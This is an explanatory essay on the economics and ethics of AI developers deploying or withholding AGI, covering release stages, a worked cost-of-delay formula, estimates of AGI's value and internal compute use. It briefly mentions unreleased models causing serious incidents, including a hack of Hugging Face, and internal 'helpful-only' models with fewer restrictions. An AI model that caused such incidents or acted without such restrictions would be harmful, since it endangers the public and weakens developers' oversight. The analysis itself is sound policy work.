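# Whether Firms Would Deploy or Withhold AGI: Economic Incentives and Legal, Ethical and Social Limits

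## What deploying or withholding an AGI means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth of ability that a person has, unlike a program that only plays chess or only translates. The few firms that train the most capable AI models, here called *developers*, are the most likely to build one. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google. A developer that builds an AGI will have to decide whether to sell access to it, keep it for its own work, hold it back while engineers make it safer, or shelve it.

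Profit and the fear of falling behind a rival give a firm reasons to deploy an AGI quickly. The law, the firm's own safety rules and unease among staff, customers and voters may give it reasons to wait. But waiting also deprives other people of benefits the system could bring, such as faster medical research. The balance between these reasons depends partly on facts about the system and partly on who would be harmed if it went wrong.

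### Which systems count as AGI

People have never agreed on what "AGI" covers. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg coined the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that another writer, Gubrud, had already coined it. The term stayed in technical papers for years, and its meaning has since slipped, according to Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

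*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines an AGI as a system that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures this by adapting human psychometric tests across ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57%, with long-term memory among its weakest areas. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades systems on performance and generality, from "emerging" to "superhuman", and grades autonomy separately, rather than setting a single threshold for AGI. Expert surveys often define AGI more simply, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), as a machine that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person does.

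The most useful definition for predicting what firms will do is close to the last of these. An AGI is an AI system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. The definition doesn't cover manual labour, and it uses skilled people as the standard because customers would otherwise hire them. It also doesn't require the system to think the way people do. If a model can do an accountant's job, its owner still has to decide whether to sell it, even if its memory works very differently from a person's.

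It is unclear whether anyone has built an AGI. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it once did under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that two months later the writer Ethan Mollick called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

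A firm can decide whether to deploy or withhold a system without settling whether it counts as AGI. The more cognitive work a system can do, the more its developer stands to gain and the more damage it could do, and neither jumps at a particular score. What developers have done with the models of 2026 is therefore decent, though imperfect, evidence of what they would do with an AGI.

### Capable, deployed, released

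*Deployment* begins when people put a system to real work, not when it is technically ready, and it can happen entirely inside the firm. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) distinguish development, when the tool is not yet operational, from internal deployment, when it performs tasks and generates value only within the organisation that made it. *Release* means deployment to people outside the firm. *Withholding* means not releasing a technically ready system, whatever the reason.

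A firm may withhold a system from the public and still use it heavily in-house. Kwon and Casper point out that the in-house version often has fewer restrictions. Staff may use a "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request, and they may let it read private code or start training runs, which no outside customer could do. They add that a system that helps to design its successor affects what the public will get later and how soon. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that the world's most advanced systems would be used first inside the firms that build them. Some may never be released, since a provider can use a model in-house for its entire lifetime, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes.

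A firm has several options between full secrecy and full release. It can confine the system to internal use and publish only what the system produces, as when an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased version of Claude. It can give access to vetted partners. It can sell access to customers while running the system on its own servers, where it can log what they do and cut them off. A general release opens the same kind of access to anyone who signs up. The last step is to release *open weights*, which means publishing the model's files for anyone to download, run and modify. A developer that discovers a problem can withdraw the system at any earlier stage, but it can't withdraw copies that other people have downloaded.

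One model can be at two of these steps at once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users. Mythos is for organisations that apply for access and pass a verification programme. It is therefore often more useful to ask which version of a model a firm released, and to whom, than to ask only whether the firm released it.

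### Restraint and ordinary delay

A firm shows *restraint* when it withholds an AGI or slows its deployment, at a cost to itself, for legal, ethical or social reasons. This excludes the common commercial reasons for holding a product back, such as when it is too expensive to run or a better one is six weeks away.

Restraint and a routine decision not to release a model can look the same from outside. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which was stronger than Mythos 5, then the company's top model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them, so the decision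 is not clear evidence of restraint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", so the company may not have given up much by keeping it in-house. OpenAI's conduct that summer is a clearer case of restraint. It slowed the release of Astra, giving up sales, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

The test is whether the firm would have released the system at that moment if it had thought the system harmless. Outsiders can seldom check this, and the firm's own account is weak evidence either way. A company may want credit for scruples that didn't affect its decision, or may prefer to describe a frightening model as routine.

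### Why known danger may not be enough

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, argues that someone might deploy an AI system they knew to be seriously dangerous, even if the danger was human extinction.

Most of the harm from human extinction would fall on people other than the one taking the risk. Someone deciding whether to use a risky system weighs all of their own gain against only their own share of the harm, so they take more risk than would be best for everyone, even if they aren't callous. Grace imagines a person who can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000, and who believes that such AI systems are gradually disempowering humanity. Hiring the AI once adds very little to that risk, and sparing humanity such a small increase isn't worth $9,900 to them, so they hire the AI.

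Another of Grace's examples is closer to a developer's position. A person can deploy the largest model yet or try to call the project off, and thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the lethal one. Trying to call the project off would badly damage their career, and they value humanity's future a great deal, but less than ten times as much as that career. Those values clearly favor deploying. If calling the project off would end the career entirely, a 1% risk would outweigh that loss only if the person valued humanity's future more than a hundred times as much as the career.

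The problem gets worse when people expect others to deploy equally dangerous systems anyway, because abstaining then means giving up the gain while preventing very little harm. Everyone can reason this way at once, including people who would have refused to deploy if the decision had been theirs alone.

This argument rests on thought experiments, so it shows that the incentive can survive but not how often it does. Grace also assumed that in many scenarios the catastrophe would come decades after the decision, long after the decision-maker had enjoyed the benefits, and this assumption looks weaker than it did in 2022. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that unreleased models have already caused serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. These incidents were far less severe than extinction,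 but harm that arrives quickly affects the same managers and shareholders who hoped to profit, which gives them more reason to be careful than they would have under Grace's long delays.

### The month-of-delay test

The argument becomes easier to handle with a few symbols. Suppose the system is ready and the firm is considering one more month of safety work. Four quantities matter:

- *M* is the profit the firm loses by waiting a month, net of what the same chips would earn elsewhere.
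- *R* is the *rivalry loss*, the market position the firm expects to lose to competitors by waiting.
- *q* is the fall in the probability of serious harm that a month's further work would bring.
- *L* is what that harm would cost the firm itself.

The firm releases now if

M + R > q × L

and otherwise it waits a month and asks again.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the new system might earn $10 billion in the month, while the same chips running an older model would earn $6 billion, so M is $4 billion. Let R be $2 billion. Suppose also that a month's work lowers the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage point, and that a disaster would cost the firm $1 trillion, perhaps everything it is worth. Waiting then costs the firm $6 billion (M + R) and saves it an expected $1 billion (0.1% of $1 trillion), so it releases the system.

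For society's side of the calculation, let the total harm H be $5 trillion, of which $4 trillion is *external harm*, which falls on people other than the firm. Society does not count the rivalry loss, because the profit one developer loses goes to another. This is a simplification, since who gets the profit matters a lot if the rival is more reckless. Waiting therefore costs society $4 billion and saves it an expected $5 billion, so society would wait.

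Profit, however, is a poor measure of what a product is worth to its buyers. Suppose customers would get another $2 billion of benefit in the month beyond what they pay. Society's cost of delay would rise to $6 billion, more than the $5 billion expected loss from a small chance of a $5 trillion disaster. Release would then be the better choice for society too.

The same invented figures show what it would take to change the firm's mind:

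| Who decides, and on what terms | Cost of waiting ($ billion) | Expected harm avoided ($ billion) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm as it stands | 6 | 1 | Release |
| The firm, with no rivalry loss | 4 | 1 | Release |
| The firm, if it bore all the harm | 6 | 5 | Release |
| The firm, with no rivalry loss and bearing all the harm | 4 | 5 | Wait |
| Society, counting customers' benefit | 6 | 5 | Release |

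With these numbers, neither removing the rivalry nor making the firm pay for everything is enough by itself, though one of them might be with different numbers.

Rivals also affect the calculation through q, the term to which Grace's point about other people's choices applies. If there is an even chance that a competitor will cause the same disaster during the month regardless, a month of care prevents only half as much, and the firm's expected saving falls from $1 billion to $500 million. Competition therefore raises the cost of waiting and reduces its benefit, and formal models of races between developers start from these two effects.

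Of the four quantities, q is the hardest to pin down. It is the amount by which a month's wait reduces the danger, not the level of danger. A system might have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but if nobody knows how to make it safer, q is close to zero and waiting a month achieves nothing. The sensible question then is whether to release the system at all, which means comparing all the profit it would ever bring with the whole expected loss. A system can also cause harm while it is kept in-house, so q has to be net of that risk. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Risk is also getting harder to measure. According to Axios, Anthropic said in its August report that it was less confident in its risk assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

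Still, the firm in the example would wait only if a month's work cut the risk by at least 0.6 percentage points, while society, even after counting the customers' benefit, would want it to wait for a cut of 0.12 points or more. Across the wide range between those figures, the firm releases a system that society would rather it held.

Withholding can also be mistaken for restraint. If the chips earn as much on the firm's own projects as they would serving customers, M is zero, and if no rival is close behind, R is zero too. The firm then has no financial reason to release even a harmless system, and customers go without $2 billion of benefit a month.

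Developers are making this choice now. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, while its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported these figures, which Anthropic published on December 4, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI also had an unreleased model that predicted text better than its best public one, and staff at both firms were arguing over whether such models should ever be sold.

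## What an AGI would be worth, and how much its developer could keep

The month-of-delay test above used invented profit figures. Replacing them requires estimating how much value an AGI would create for everyone and how much of that value its developer could keep as profit. Economists' estimates of the total value differ by a factor of several hundred, partly because some are valuing the chatbots of 2024 and others a machine that can do everything. Writers on AI pay less attention to the developer's share, although a firm deciding whether to release a system cares only about what it can keep.

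### Valuing automation task by task

The usual method treats a job as a bundle of tasks. An accountant reconciles ledgers, drafts letters and calms down clients, and a machine may be able to do some of these and not others. The yearly saving from automation is then

annual saving = W × s × c

where *W* is the wage bill, *s* is the share of it that pays for tasks the system takes over, and *c* is the fraction of the cost that the system saves on each of those tasks. With a world wage bill of $60 trillion, a 30% share of tasks and a 70% saving, the result is $12.6 trillion a year. A 70% saving means that work for which someone used to pay a person $100 now takes $30 worth of chips, electricity and supervision.

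Official statistics give a wage bill close to that round number. World output in 2025 was $118.35 trillion, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, which carries World Bank data, and labour's share of it was 52.6%, according to the United Nations' *Reduced inequalities*. Multiplying the two gives about $62.3 trillion, which raises the yearly saving to $13.1 trillion. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains that this measure of labour income includes what self-employed people earn from their work, which is appropriate here because an AGI could replace a freelance translator as easily as a salaried one. For the United States alone, ALFRED's *National Income* puts employees' pay at an annual rate of $16.35 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, and the same percentages give a saving of $3.4 trillion.

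The 30% and 70% figures are illustrative, and the result is proportional to each. A 30% share would follow if, for example, half of all pay went to cognitive work and the AGI took over 60% of that half.

The formula also leaves a good deal out. An employer's saving is a gain to society only if the people who used to do the work find something else worth doing or enjoy the free time. But people also buy more of a thing when its price falls. Someone who would never pay a lawyer $400 to read a lease might pay $5, and the old wage bill doesn't include that benefit or the value of a drug that nobody would otherwise have discovered. The $13.1 trillion is the annual saving after customers have switched over, which could take many years.

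### Why some estimates are far higher

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), imagined AI raising everyone on Earth to a living standard considered comfortable in rich countries. World output would have to rise about tenfold, from $76 trillion a year to $750 trillion. At a 5% discount rate, the extra income, received every year forever, is worth (750 − 76) ÷ 0.05, or roughly $13,500 trillion today. Russell's figure is the value of reaching that standard, and it gives little indication of how or when the world would get there. A thirty-year delay would cut the present value by more than three-quarters.

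In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether AI could make world output grow about ten times as fast as its current rate of about 3% a year. Their main reason for thinking it could is that AI would turn labour into something people can manufacture. Doubling the number of workers and machines roughly doubles output, and it also doubles the number of people having ideas, which raises output further. This feedback has been weak in modern times because human populations grow slowly whatever the economy does. An economy that could spend its income on more AI workers would avoid that limit. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that high confidence in it was unwarranted.

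*GATE* (2025) describes a simulator from the research group Epoch AI that includes a similar loop. Investment buys computing power, computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the added output pays for more investment. The model also includes adjustment costs, which penalise a very fast build-up, and treats technology as "semi-endogenous", meaning that progress depends on research effort but gets harder as technology advances. Because users set the parameters themselves, GATE is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for quoting a single value of AGI.

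In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), growth depends mainly on how complex human tasks are assumed to be. If some tasks always remain too complex for machines, automation proceeds slowly and output grows by about 2% a year, much as it does now. If complexity has a limit, machines eventually reach it, after 20 years in the baseline AGI scenario and five in the aggressive one. Capital can then substitute for labour in every task, so a shortage of workers no longer limits what additional machines can produce. Output growth in the baseline scenario settles at 18% a year, which doubles output about every four years.

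Wages in that scenario rise a little at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains this as a race between automation, which lowers wages, and the build-up of capital, which raises pay for the tasks that people still do. AGI could therefore be very valuable to the world as a whole while most people suffer heavy losses.

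Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, describes a less extreme version of the same future. He separates *bottleneck* work, which growth can't continue without, from *supplementary* work, which it can. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, and output then grows at the same rate as computing power. People may keep some supplementary work permanently, because using chips on it isn't worthwhile. Wages end up roughly equal to the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and labour's share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Even when AGI also does the science, growth stays exponential and doesn't accelerate without limit.

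### Acemoglu's low estimate, and bottlenecks

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which uses nearly the same formula as the worked case. Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the US economy. He judged that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He estimated that AI would cut labour costs on these tasks by 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of such tasks, so the total cost saving was about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%, his upper estimate of the rise in productivity over the whole decade. He lowered it to 0.53% to allow for hard tasks, where success depends on context and the answer is difficult to check.

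Putting Acemoglu's inputs into the formula with the same $62.3 trillion makes it possible to see where the gap comes from:

| Inputs | Share of tasks | Labour cost saved | Annual saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 4.6% | 27% | $0.77 trillion |
| The worked case | 30% | 70% | $13.1 trillion |

The second saving is 17 times the first, because the share of tasks is 6.5 times as large and the saving per task is 2.6 times as large.

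Both of Acemoglu's inputs are now out of date. The 23% came from research on computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a system built for one job, whereas a general model spreads its cost over millions of users. The 27% was an average from two experiments in which people wrote documents or answered customers' questions using an early chatbot. In 2026 developers sell agents that do long pieces of work by themselves, including software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualized revenue of about $108 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If buyers are getting at least what they pay for, these two firms are already delivering a seventh of the $0.77 trillion, less than three years into Acemoglu's ten-year forecast. His point about hard tasks has held up better, since AI is still weakest at work whose quality is hard to judge quickly.

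None of this makes the highest estimates right, because tasks that stay slow can limit everything else. Suppose a product needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and machines take over a fraction *a* of the work at no cost and in no time. If the people who did that work move to the remaining tasks, output rises to

1 ÷ (1 − a)

times what it was. Automating 30% of the work raises output by 43%, once. Automating 90% raises it tenfold, and 99% a hundredfold. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks, and these may be the ones that machines find hardest. An AI could design a drug in an afternoon and still have to wait years for the clinical trial. Aghion, Jones and Jones made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019): growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

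Restrepo argues that a true AGI would automate the bottlenecks too, because he assumes that computing power can do all economically valuable work. The definition of AGI used here covers only cognitive work, so building sites, hospital wards and power stations could continue to hold the economy back until robots can do the physical work there. The formula is a reasonable guide for that period. The estimates of explosive growth describe what might come afterwards. They depend on automating every task and on reinvesting output in more machine workers, neither of which the formula includes. Progress since 2024 has made full automation much more believable for office work, where Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario, which they meant as the aggressive one, no longer looks extreme. That progress is weaker evidence about how quickly the physical economy would follow.

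### How much of the value the developer keeps

Even if the saving is $13.1 trillion a year, the developer's share depends on the price it can charge. In the example of work that used to cost $100 and now takes $30 of resources, the developer and its customers divide $70 of new value. If the developer can charge $100, it keeps all $70. If competition forces the price down to $30, customers get the full $70.

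History suggests a price close to $30. The economist William Nordhaus's 2004 working paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators in American business kept about 2.2% of the value they created between 1948 and 2001. The 2005 revision, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, again concluded that their share was minuscule. The alchemist's fallacy is to assume that gold will keep its old price even after other people learn to make it from lead.

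At 2.2%, innovators would keep about $280 billion a year of the original $12.6 trillion, or $288 billion with the official wage figures. At 20%, they would keep about $2.5 trillion or $2.6 trillion. The price of the $100 task would be $31.54 at 2.2% and $44 at 20%. An unchallenged monopolist might keep much more than 20%. In the standard textbook case, with one seller and straight-line demand, profit is half of all the value the product could have created.

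Nordhaus's 2.2% is an average over the whole life of an innovation, and this matters for a firm thinking about timing. He estimated that innovators start by keeping about 7% of the value and that their advantage then wears away at about 20% a year. A simple version of the calculation gives

share kept over time = a × d ÷ (d + λ)

where *a* is the share kept at the start, λ is the yearly rate at which it fades, and *d* is the discount rate, less any growth in the value itself. With *a* at 7%, λ at 20% and *d* at about 9%, the answer is 2.2%. So the first year looks much better than the average: 7% of $13.1 trillion is over $900 billion, if customers adopted the system at once. But AI firms copy one another faster than most industries did in the twentieth century. If the advantage halved every six months, λ would be about 139% a year, and the share kept over time would fall to 0.4%.

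There are good reasons to doubt that AGI would follow the average. Nordhaus's data cover both patented drugs and better ways of stacking shelves. Few firms can afford to train a leading AI model, which should help them keep more of the value. But a customer can often switch to another firm's model by editing a few lines of code.

Price competition is already visible in AI developers' accounts. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It would have grown by about $600 million more without price cuts on new models and contract discounts. OpenAI also made "aggressive price cuts", according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Both firms still grew, but the cuts passed some of the value of better models to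 customers.

Models with open weights push prices down further. Once the files are public, any company with suitable chips can run the model and sell access, so the price tends towards the cost of running it. A developer can then charge a premium only for what its own model does better, and that premium shrinks when the next open model comes out. If an open model can do the $100 task for $35, nobody will pay much more than $35 for a closed one that does it equally well. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in early December 2026 and that early users received it well.

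Rivals can also learn from a model without having its files, by sending it many questions and training their own model on the answers. This technique is known as *distillation*. The copy is usually worse than the original but costs far less to make. Distillation requires access to the model, so the developer's advantage may start to fade faster once it releases the system.

A developer that can't get enough chips can't serve everyone, so it has less reason to lower prices. But whoever supplies the chips can then charge more and take part of the profit. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed its operating loss in the third quarter mainly on computing bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts. Its operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and a charge for matching employees' donations, fell from 19% to 15%. If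 an AGI cost $30 to run on a task worth $100, a 15% margin would mean a price of about $35, and the developer would keep roughly 8% of the value created.

### What developers earned in 2026

Actual revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Nolan reports. Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, up from about $6.7 billion the quarter before, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). The two companies' figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share on some of those channels.

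In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared such results with earlier predictions. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, had expected the two firms' combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it had reached $100 billion by July. Company leaders' predictions were closer but slightly too optimistic. This record is a reason to be wary of low estimates of demand for AI.

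It isn't evidence that developers can keep much of what they create. The $108 billion a year that the two firms were taking in is only about 0.17% of the world's labour income, and both had operating losses in the third quarter. Anthropic lost $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion according to 凤凰网, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, but *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives $13.5 billion. These losses show how far revenue is from the profit in Nordhaus's estimate, but they don't show that selling AI is a bad business, because much of the money was spent on future models.

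Revenue can also stall quickly. Forlini reports that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, unchanged from two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations. Its new model, GPT-6.2, had disappointed some early users, one of whom did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for writing code, while Google's newest model was gaining customers. Annualised revenue is an informal measure, since a firm can calculate it from one good month or even one good day. Still, a firm whose customers leave after one disappointing model has little power to keep the value it creates.

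Share prices give a rough idea of what investors expect. Landymore reports that Anthropic's stock-market launch in November valued it at $1.5 trillion, and The Straits Times reported that OpenAI was raising money that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. To justify paying the combined $2.75 trillion, an investor who wants a 10% return and expects profits to stay level would need the two firms to earn $275 billion a year between them, which is very close to 2.2% of the worked case. The match is partly luck, because a different required return would change it, and the valuations also reflect expected growth and the chance that neither firm ever builds an AGI. But investors don't seem to be counting on these two firms to keep $2.6 trillion a year.

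### Whether the prize makes release inevitable

Sums as large as Russell's make it likely that somebody will eventually deploy an AGI, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a particular firm will release a particular system this month.

A developer would keep only a small fraction of what an AGI is worth to the world. Of $13.1 trillion a year, innovators as a group might keep $288 billion. A developer that captured a third of that would earn $96 billion a year, or $8 billion a month, once customers had fully adopted the system. In the first month, they would have adopted only a little of it. If adoption had reached a tenth of its final level, the developer would earn $800 million that month, minus whatever its older models were already earning on the same chips.

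A month's delay also doesn't always destroy a month's profit. If a firm's advantage starts to fade only when it releases the system, because rivals have to see the product before they can copy it, then waiting moves the whole stream of profits back by a month and costs only the interest. If rivals are going to catch up on their own schedule regardless, the firm loses the most profitable month for good. The formula for the share kept over time gives a cost for each case, as a fraction of everything the firm expects to earn from the system:

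| How the firm's advantage fades | Share of the value it keeps over time | Expected profit lost by waiting a month |
|---|---|---|
| By 20% a year, starting at release | 2.2% | 0.75% |
| By 20% a year, starting now | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| By half every six months, starting now | 0.4% | about 12% |

The firm in the last row stands to gain by far the least but has by far the strongest reason to hurry. These figures assume that customers adopt the system at once. Slower adoption would make the first month less valuable and lower the cost of waiting in the second and third rows.

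The percentages in the last column do not depend on how much the AGI is worth, and the result of the month-of-delay test may not either. The firm releases if M + R > q × L. A more valuable AGI raises M and R because the firm has more to lose by waiting. But a catastrophe that destroyed the firm would also destroy those future profits, so L rises in the same proportion. Doubling the AGI's value then doubles both sides and does not change the decision. A firm with its entire future at stake should wait whenever a month's work would cut the chance of ruin by more than the percentage in the last column. For the firm in the first row, that threshold is 0.75 percentage points, close to the 0.6 points in the earlier example.

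The cancellation isn't perfect. If the firm expects to survive an accident and lose only a tenth of its value, the threshold is ten times higher. A bigger prize also attracts more competitors, who make any lead fade faster. The firm's calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else, however large the prize is.

OpenAI slowed its release of Astra in the summer of 2026 even though the long-run prize was no smaller than at any other time, which is a small piece of evidence that deployment is not inevitable. A shortage of cash could still force a firm to release sooner. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to reports that Forlini cites, and has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round. But a source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate. OpenAI could afford to wait a month, though flat sales before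 a planned stock-market listing in 2027 give its managers a reason not to.

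## Selling access or keeping the system for the firm's own use

In the first version of the month-of-delay test, a firm that waited kept selling its older model and left the new system idle. A real developer could use the new system for its own research, which might be worth more to the firm than what customers would pay for access. The firm could then have a commercial reason to withhold an AGI, even if it had no concerns about safety.

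### Three uses for the same chips

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) divides a developer's computing power, or *compute*, among three uses: serving customers, capability research (which produces stronger models) and safety research (which makes those models less likely to cause harm). A chip can do only one of these at a time. Gan notes that Anthropic, in its stock-market filing, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Anthropic also reports that demand has historically exceeded its capacity. When chips are that scarce, serving another customer leaves less compute for research.

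This can reverse the result of the test. In the earlier example, M, the profit lost by waiting, was $4 billion ($10 billion from the new system less $6 billion from the older one). Suppose now that the older model is cheap to run and can earn its $6 billion on half the chips. The firm gives the freed half to its researchers, who use the new system on them, and it values the resulting progress at another $6 billion. Then

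M = 10 − (6 + 6) = −2

and the firm gains $2 billion by not selling. The rivalry loss R was also $2 billion, so M + R is zero. That is less than the $1 billion of expected harm that the month's wait avoids, and the firm withholds.

At exactly these figures, a firm that believed the system harmless would be indifferent between selling access and withholding it. But R would probably shrink too, because a firm whose research is speeding up loses less ground to its rivals while it waits. If R fell to $1 billion, the firm would withhold the system even if it believed it harmless.

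The $1 billion figure is also doubtful because it is based on a month of safety work. If the firm spends that month using the system to help build its successor, the delay may not reduce the danger at all. The firm would still take most of the risks of using the system, even though customers had no access to it.

The $6 billion for research is the hardest number to defend, because a month of a developer's progress has no market price. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. That is a guess, but limited compute came up in ten of the interviews as a reason to keep such systems in-house.

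OpenAI has since offered some evidence from its own use. Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's coding agent, Codex: "Astra was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". Sottiaux said productivity had risen so much that some products planned for mid-2027 would ship at the company's 2026 developer conference. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. Over 250 working days, that is at least $150,000 a year in potential sales per researcher, which looks cheap if the agents do even a modest part of three people's work. Sottiaux was also promoting a product that had just gone on sale, so he had a reason to overstate the advantage. OpenAI still chose to release Astra,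 despite the advantage of keeping it to itself.

### What a firm gives away by selling

The most common reason Field and colleagues heard for keeping research-capable systems in-house was to preserve a competitive advantage, which came up in 12 of their 25 interviews. A rival that buys access can use the system to speed up its own research or distil the system into a cheaper model. One participant expected developers to do the distilling themselves. They would train a very large model, never release it, and sell smaller models distilled from it.

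A developer might also want to compete with its customers. Suppose an AGI can do a $100 accounting task for $30. The developer could sell access to accountants, or open its own accountancy practice and charge clients a little under $100. A firm with no close rival could in principle earn as much by charging accountants nearly $100 for access, but it would have to guess what each customer could afford. Each sale would also give competitors more of the AGI's answers to learn from, whereas outsiders would see only the finished accounts if the developer did the work itself.

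The same reasoning applies to drug design, financial trading and any other business where a lead in skill is worth more than the fees from sharing it. Kwon and Casper add that a firm can give an internal system full access to its users' behavioural data, for instance to make its products more engaging, and can have the system plan its strategy. They think automating such scarce expertise gives a firm advantages "too valuable to forego".

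An AI developer that wants to compete with its customers faces practical limits. It has no accountancy licence, client list or drug-trial department, and it can't enter every industry at once. Competing would also give its existing customers a strong reason to buy from someone else. It is most tempting in work that needs few staff and little permission, and AI research fits that description better than almost any other work.

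### The case for selling

A developer can sell access at any level of capability, and the cost of preparing a system for sale is small compared with the revenue. A firm with millions of users already has billing systems and support staff. Customers will pay more for a better system, and the firm earns nothing from them on a system it doesn't sell.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026), a technology podcast host, argues that this understates the effort. Before a release, the firm has to build safeguards and user interfaces, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners, deal with lawyers, and train the model on things its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. Patel expects the leading developers to stop selling anything close to their best models as AI research speeds up. The engineers who prepare a release could be working on the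 next model, and when research is faster, a delay of the same length would lose more progress. Under the test, a release mostly uses staff time, which may be scarcer than money.

But developers also need the money. Financial pressure was the most common reason Field and colleagues heard for expecting release, cited in ten interviews. "Holding a model back is expensive," said one participant, a startup founder, who noted that developers have to show investors growing revenue to raise tens of billions of dollars. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion in October, against $131 billion on hand. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that the company owes this money whatever happens, while its customers can leave at any time.

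Anthropic's filing also gives a reason to keep computing power for internal use. According to Mowshowitz, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. It therefore needs many of its chips for research, but it also needs sales to pay for them.

A firm can partly escape this bind by selling weaker models and keeping the strongest for itself, since many customers don't need the strongest. *A Change in AI Strategy* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that the most advanced models' share of all the text that AI models process fell from 53% in August to the mid-40s by early October. So the need for revenue, though a strong reason to sell some models, is a weaker reason to sell the AGI itself.

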